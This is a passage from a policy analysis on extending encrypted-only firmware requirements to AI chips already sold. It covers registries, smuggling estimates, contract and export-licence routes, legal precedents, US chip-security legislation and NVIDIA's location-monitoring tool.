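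Governments could also buy old chips and destroy them. The Ampere GPUs in the table originally cost about $12 billion and the Hoppers about $129 billion, by Epoch's estimates. Used chips should cost less, but a government that announced it wanted millions of them would push prices up. Buying every Ampere would remove less than 2% of the computing power in the table. A voluntary scheme would also attract owners with worn or idle chips first, and an owner planning to break the rule would not sell.

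The cheapest choice is to wait for owners to retire the chips. This works reasonably well for a rule about frontier models, because the old chips' share falls quickly. But when a cloud company replaces its H100s, it can resell them to smaller buyers unknown to regulators, so a large stock in a few known buildings could become scattered.

### Existing chips under an international agreement

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international body that would keep a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Chips without guarantee processors would be registered too, so that nobody could legally stockpile them in an undeclared data centre. National intelligence agencies would look for violations, much as they do for nuclear weapons technology.

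They would probably exempt gaming GPUs, and they accept that some people would still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power. They think the system could still govern the most powerful models, which need far more chips. That argument is fairly strong while advanced training requires tens of thousands of accelerators, but it becomes weaker if better algorithms let a small cluster produce a dangerous model.

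Encrypted-only firmware could fit into their plan as a temporary measure, since they expect the international body to begin with a "better-than-nothing interim standard" based on existing technology. But they warn that commercial security features would often not be secure enough for international verification.

### Chips whose location is unknown

Every option except retirement requires knowing where the chips are. Customs and production data show this roughly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. A separate Epoch AI estimate, based on who bought the chips and excluding smuggling, puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. The two estimates use different methods and dates, so the difference between them is not a count of smuggled chips.

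The same analysis cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024, with large uncertainty. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that smugglers sent $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. That would be 120,000 H100s at $25,000 each, or 86,000 if the price included complete servers at about $35,000 per GPU.

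Even 120,000 H100s are less than 1% of the computing power in the table, but they are enough for twelve clusters of 10,000 GPUs. Their owners also have a strong reason to avoid an update that would connect the chips to an authority.

Comparing the number of chips sold with the number declared to a registry could show that some were missing. NVIDIA could use the GPUs' attestation keys to make the comparison chip by chip. But chips that had broken and been scrapped would be missing too, which would make stolen ones hard to identify. If owners scrapped 3% of their Hoppers each year, about 530,000 of the 5.9 million would be gone after three years, several times the number that smugglers are thought to have taken in 2024. To tell scrapped chips from stolen ones, the authority would need proof that each scrapped chip had been destroyed. For chips scrapped before the registry began, it would have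 to rely on the owners' word.

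## Law, contracts and public statements: who would have to agree

NVIDIA could block an encrypted-only update by declining to sign it, and owners could keep it off their machines by not installing it. As of early December 2026, no American law or export rule required NVIDIA to sign such an update or owners to install it. The chip-security bill closest to passing would apply to some chips after sale, but only abroad, and it covers where chips are, not how they exchange data. NVIDIA's contracts are a more promising route, because its customers want the next generation of chips.

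### The parties and what each controls

| Party | What it controls | Could it block the update? | Could it compel others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Firmware signature, drivers, supply of new chips | Yes, everywhere | Partly, through supply and support |
| Server makers | Testing and distribution for their own models | For a time | Rarely |
| Owner | Installation | Yes, on its own machines | No, but it can set terms for tenants |
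| Tenants | Rental contracts | Sometimes | Large tenants could demand the update |
| Lenders | Loans secured on GPUs | Sometimes | They could make it a loan condition |
| US government | Export licences and federal law | Yes, through NVIDIA | Abroad through licences, at home with a new law |
| Other governments | Law where the chips are | Yes, on their territory | Yes, over local owners |

A reluctant distributor can delay even an urgent update. In December 2016, Samsung prepared an update to stop its fire-prone Galaxy Note 7 phones from charging. The American carrier Verizon at first refused to send it out, because some customers had no other phone, but agreed some weeks later. A server maker might similarly delay an update if it feared leaving a hospital or bank without working machines. NVIDIA depends less on others for its own DGX servers, since it publishes their firmware itself.

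Lenders have a say because some companies borrow against their GPUs. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, raised $2.3 billion this way in 2023. A lender normally expects the borrower to protect the value of the collateral. Suppose a company rents out 10,000 GPUs all year at $3 an hour each, for revenue of $263 million. If the update cut training throughput by 11.7% and tenants demanded a matching discount, the company would lose about $31 million a year and might need its lender's consent before installing the update.

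Tenants could also push for the update. An AI developer worried about thieves copying its model from a rented cluster might pay more for encrypted links.

### NVIDIA's terms of sale and licences

NVIDIA sells its hardware but licenses its software. According to its product documents, the standard terms of sale that come with the order acknowledgement apply unless NVIDIA and the buyer have signed a separate agreement. The largest cloud companies have probably negotiated such agreements. Those contracts are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether any covers an update that removes functions.

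NVIDIA's standard software licence forbids customers from reverse-engineering the software or bypassing its security mechanisms, so an owner who broke an encrypted-only mode could lose the right to use NVIDIA's drivers. But the licence was written for software that customers choose to install, and gives NVIDIA no obvious right to alter a machine that already works.

Patent law would not help NVIDIA much either. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a company's patent rights in a product end when it sells the product, whatever restrictions it attaches. After selling an H100, NVIDIA could enforce restrictions on it only through a contract, which might not bind a second-hand buyer.

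Around the end of 2017, NVIDIA changed the driver licence for its GeForce gaming GPUs, including existing ones, to bar most use in data centres. It could similarly require encrypted links in the licence for a new data-centre driver. Most large companies would probably comply, but the chip would still accept unencrypted data, so NVIDIA would have to discover any breach and go to court.

### Updates that removed functions

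Sony's PlayStation 3 came with "Other OS", a feature that let owners install Linux. In April 2010, Sony removed it with firmware version 3.21, citing security. Owners who declined the update lost access to Sony's online network and could not play games that needed newer firmware. Some owners sued in California. A judge dismissed the case in 2011, an appeals court revived part of it in 2014, and Sony settled in 2018 for $3.75 million. The revived claims concerned Sony's advertising, so a manufacturer's statements to buyers may matter more in court than the removal itself.

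The US Air Force had built a supercomputer from about 1,700 PlayStation 3 consoles. The Air Force did not need Sony's online network, so it could skip the firmware update that removed Linux support. But consoles sent to Sony for repair came back with the new firmware and could no longer run Linux. The owner of an AI cluster could face the same problem if NVIDIA updated every GPU that it repaired or replaced.

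In 2016, many HP printers began rejecting ink cartridges with other companies' chips. HP settled one American lawsuit for $1.5 million, and Italy's competition authority fined it €10 million in 2020, partly for not clearly telling buyers about the restriction. A later American case, whose plaintiffs included businesses, ended in a settlement that gave ordinary class members no money but let owners of certain models decline updates that block cartridges. A similar right to decline updates would be worth more to a GPU owner than a small payment, and it would defeat an encrypted-only rule.

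Server owners have accepted the loss of a function when the reason was technical. In 2014, Intel found a fault in a processor feature that speeds up some databases and other programs, and issued an update that turned the feature off. Server makers included the update in their ordinary firmware. Intel could cite a risk of wrong results, whereas an encrypted-only update would restrict a chip that worked as intended.

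NVIDIA's record suggests it would be reluctant to agree. In early 2015, one of its drivers stopped owners of some laptops from running their GPUs above the standard speed, and NVIDIA restored the option after complaints. In 2021, it roughly halved the speed at which a new gaming GPU could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to discourage miners from buying up the supply. It said then that it would not limit GPUs it had already sold.

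Governments have sometimes compelled owners to update expensive equipment. In November 2020, the US aviation regulator required airlines to install new flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX before flying it again. In 2015, Germany's vehicle regulator ordered a recall of 2.4 million Volkswagen diesels, most of which needed new engine software. Local authorities could take a car off the road if its owner refused. Both regulators already controlled the use of the machines, since an aircraft needs a certificate to fly and a car needs registration. However, a company generally needs no permit to run a GPU in its own building.

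### What a business buyer could claim in the US, EU and China

An American business whose GPUs lost a function would rely mainly on its contract, because many consumer-protection laws would not apply. Sellers often cap their liability at the purchase price. Warranty claims on goods normally expire four years after delivery, so claims over the first H100s, delivered in late 2022, were expiring by late 2026. If NVIDIA changed a GPU without permission, the owner might have a stronger claim under the federal law against damaging computers, but that claim would be hard to make if the owner had knowingly installed the update.

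If Congress ordered the change, owners could seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. When a rule restricts property without seizing it, courts usually weigh the owner's loss and reasonable expectations against the character of the rule. An owner whose GPUs still did 80–90% of their former work would probably lose.

EU law lets consumers end a contract for digital content if the supplier makes the content appreciably worse, but it does not give businesses this right. National law may help them, as in Germany, where courts can strike out unfair standard terms even between companies.

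The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, requires manufacturers to deliver security updates separately from updates that change functions, where technically feasible. NVIDIA would therefore have difficulty bundling an encrypted-only mode with an urgent security fix. The act covers products already on the market by that date only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, and an update of this size might count as a substantial modification.

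Obeying an American order could bring NVIDIA into conflict with Chinese law. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue organisations that carry out another country's discriminatory restrictions against them. China's cybersecurity law also forbids suppliers from installing malicious programs, and officials might argue that firmware controlled from abroad counts as malicious. Chinese officials can exclude a supplier without a lawsuit, as they did in 2023 when they barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products made by Micron, an American memory maker.

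### US chip-security legislation in December 2026

Congress was close to voting on three chip bills at the start of December 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed on 3 December to attach them to the annual defence bill. Earlier that day, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), an advocate of tighter rules gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

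The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Only the Chip Security Act would impose requirements on the chips themselves. It has broad support, and a House committee approved it 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

Congressional leaders had not yet published the final wording. The most detailed recent version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show whether someone had illegally diverted the chip.

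The requirement would apply to some chips already sold. Suppose a Malaysian company bought an H100 in 2023. The requirement would not apply while the company kept the chip and used it in the same way, but selling the chip to another Malaysian company in 2028 would trigger it.

The amendment names firmware as one option for the mechanism, which could also use software, hardware or physical checks such as audits. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, presents this freedom as a strength because chipmakers could choose whatever is feasible.

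Huizenga's text does not direct the Commerce Department to require an encrypted-only mode. One clause rules out reading the section as an order to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch. Another does the same for chips in the United States, where most AI computing power is. The text also excludes CPUs and network switch chips. These clauses do not remove the department's powers under other laws.

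Earlier drafts came somewhat closer to the idea of a guarantee processor. A July 2025 redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), mentions studying ways to verify a chip's workload and to change how illicitly acquired chips function. The 2026 amendment mentions neither, so the bill's sponsors seem to have moved away from controlling what chips do.

The timetable would also be slow. If the amendment became law in December 2026, the first rule would be due by December 2027. The department would then have until December 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more years to require them. Even then, it could require them only when a chip crossed a border or changed hands abroad. By December 2030, owners will probably have retired most of today's Hopper chips.

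### Export rules that reach installed chips

The Commerce Department has already regulated the use of chips in foreign data centres. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an overseas data centre needs a US licence to supply companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027.

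The usual American formula multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic, this gives:

1,980 × 8 = 15,840 points; 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = 758 chips

The rule applies to a data centre that rents the equivalent of about 760 H100s to Chinese companies, even if it bought the chips years ago. The rule restricts who may use the chips, whether or not their firmware changes.

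The department also began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Export licences can carry conditions. The department could, for example, let a company in Singapore import 5,000 new GPUs only after updating the firmware on its 2,000 Hoppers. Nobody has announced such a condition, but it would need less new legal authority than a general order to owners.

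### NVIDIA's promise and China's questions

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "back door" risks in its H20 export chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, but published no evidence of a back door.

NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on 5 August in a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, writing that NVIDIA's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or back doors. He compared such features to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 while planning to keep copies of its keys. A researcher found a way around the key-copying system the next year, and the project failed. But Reber accepted monitoring and updates that work with the user's knowledge and consent.

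NVIDIA repeated the promise in December 2025, when it announced monitoring software for data-centre GPUs. It told Wccftech that its GPUs had no feature that let NVIDIA or anyone else disable them remotely. A CNBC report carried by Vietnam Star quotes the company calling the data it receives "read-only telemetry", meaning that the software sends measurements but cannot control the machine.

An encrypted-only mode would make that promise hard to keep. If a GPU accepted work only after an outside authority had approved its keys, the authority could stop the GPU by withholding approval. Buyers who had relied on NVIDIA's statements might then bring the kind of advertising claim that survived in the Sony case. NVIDIA could reduce the problem by letting guarantee processors read their list of approved devices from a local table, so that no outsider had to approve each start-up, but whoever could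 change the table's rules would still have power over the chip.

China would probably object to any compulsory version. Beijing condemned the three chip bills in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), although none of them would go as far as an encrypted-only mode.

NVIDIA may be more flexible in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, recalled NVIDIA's staff responding to the Act's tracking measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". An industry group that includes NVIDIA had called the same measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said NVIDIA never put its view in writing. The conversation was about finding chips, which is technically much easier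 than controlling all their links.

### From optional monitoring to a condition of supply

NVIDIA's monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, was optional at launch. It reports a GPU's health and location and uses attestation to check that the GPU is running approved firmware. It works on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, according to Converge Digest. NVIDIA told Martin that the software monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Although the software is free, that is only a little over 1% of the 8.4 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs sold by autumn 2025.

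On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no start date and cites an estimate that the tool can locate GPUs to within about 20 miles at best. This could distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but perhaps not from the Malaysian city just across the strait.

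NVIDIA has attached other conditions to its chips. Faisal reports that neoclouds must give NVIDIA their customer lists before it allocates them any GPUs. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that NVIDIA also told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Such terms can affect machines that a customer already owns, because the customer wants to get more of them.

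A reseller with a business in Malaysia told Martin that it would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval for GPUs. NVIDIA could similarly make an encrypted-only update a condition of supply, and Fleet Intelligence could check whether customers had installed it. Agreement on the update would be harder to reach than agreement on monitoring, which uses almost no computing power and leaves the owner in control.

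### The routes compared

| Route | Who would have to agree | Sold chips it could reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary adoption for security | NVIDIA and each owner | Those whose owners want protection | Owners planning to break a rule would stay out |
| Condition of support | NVIDIA and server makers | Those that need new drivers or repairs | Slow, and open to legal challenge |
| Supply or cloud contracts | NVIDIA or large tenants, and each owner | Those whose owners want new chips or customers | The largest buyers can bargain |
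| Export licences | US government, NVIDIA and foreign buyers | Those abroad whose owners want more chips | No reach inside the United States |
| Domestic law | A legislature and NVIDIA | All declared chips in the country | Needs a new law and inspectors |
| Treaty | Several governments and NVIDIA | All declared chips in member countries | Slow, and foreign governments must trust the firmware |

Voluntary adoption would appeal most to companies that fear model theft. They would probably want a mode they could turn off when something broke, as they can with NVIDIA's confidential computing (CC) mode. NVIDIA could release that version first and learn from it, but it would not constrain owners.

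Making encrypted-only mode a condition of support would attract competition regulators' attention, because NVIDIA supplies so much of the market. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for abusing a dominant position. NVIDIA would have a better defence if a government had asked for the restriction and the company gained no sales from it.

Contracts would work best on smaller cloud companies that depend on NVIDIA for new chips. They would work less well on the five companies that hold most of the world's AI computing power, because these are NVIDIA's most valuable customers and several design their own accelerators.

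Congress could borrow from aviation law by requiring a permit to operate more than, say, 10,000 advanced accelerators together, and making the updated firmware a condition of the permit. Small owners would be exempt. The government would also have to order or persuade NVIDIA to write the firmware.

A treaty would still need domestic laws to bind owners in each country. It would also have to address NVIDIA's sole control of the signing key, because the Chinese government distrusted the H20 in 2025 and would be unlikely to accept new firmware based only on an American company's assurances. Joint review of the source code might help, but NVIDIA has never publicly offered that to foreign governments.

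### The dispute over compulsion

Supporters of a mandatory update can point out that many of the relevant chips are already in data centres. Owners who planned to exceed a limit would be the least likely to install the update voluntarily, and even a well-meaning developer would hesitate to lose a tenth of its training speed if its rivals did not. A rule that applied to everyone would remove this disadvantage.

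Opponents can reply that a rule for new chips would soon cover most computing power without altering anyone's existing property. That is a good answer for a rule about the most advanced models, but a poor one for a fixed cap on computation, because old chips could still exceed the cap.

A government could meet part of the property objection by compensating owners. If an update made a $25,000 Hopper 11.7% less productive, compensation in proportion to the original price would be $2,925. Paying that for all 5.9 million Hoppers would cost about $17 billion. Used chips are worth less, so the fair amount would be lower. Compensation would not satisfy an owner who objected to outside control itself.

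The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that even compulsory location checks would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that chips already send out data about their temperature and power use, so adding location requires little technical change. That reply is fairly convincing for location software, but it does not apply to an encrypted-only mode, which would change the start-up firmware and could stop a whole fleet if someone stole or misused a key.

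The Action Fund also complains of a "Catch-22", in which industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology. NVIDIA and a willing customer could try to break this deadlock by running the update on a few hundred GPUs for six months, publishing the failures and inviting outsiders to attack it. The trial would show whether the encrypted-only mode was reliable before any legislature had to decide on it.

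Finally, buyers might turn to other makers if they came to believe that NVIDIA's chips could be controlled remotely. The U.S. House of Representatives amendment accounts for this risk by letting the Commerce Department waive its requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness. Outside China, owners could not quickly replace millions of GPUs, and a law could impose the same rule on AMD, Google and Amazon. The objection is much stronger in China, because Huawei already offers an alternative and the government wants companies to use it.

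### An update that cannot turn against its owner

The guarantee processor belongs to a wider set of proposals known as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Its design includes a safeguard that no future update may make the device act against its owner. An owner might accept a limit on cluster size, for example, but would want assurance that a later update could not copy the owner's data, impose new limits without consent or shut down the chips during a trade dispute.

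Technology alone could not provide this assurance on existing GPUs, because NVIDIA, or a government able to give it orders, could always sign new firmware with harsher rules. An owner could refuse to install it, but not for long if the chip's licences required recent firmware.

As a contractual substitute, NVIDIA could promise that an owner who accepted version 20 could keep it for the life of the chip, with no new restrictions, and that security fixes would come separately. An independent laboratory could check each fix before the owner installed it. The owner would then run some risk from unfixed flaws, and the regulator could not tighten the rules on that chip. A court or a new law could override the contract, so a foreign buyer would still have to trust the American government as well as NVIDIA.
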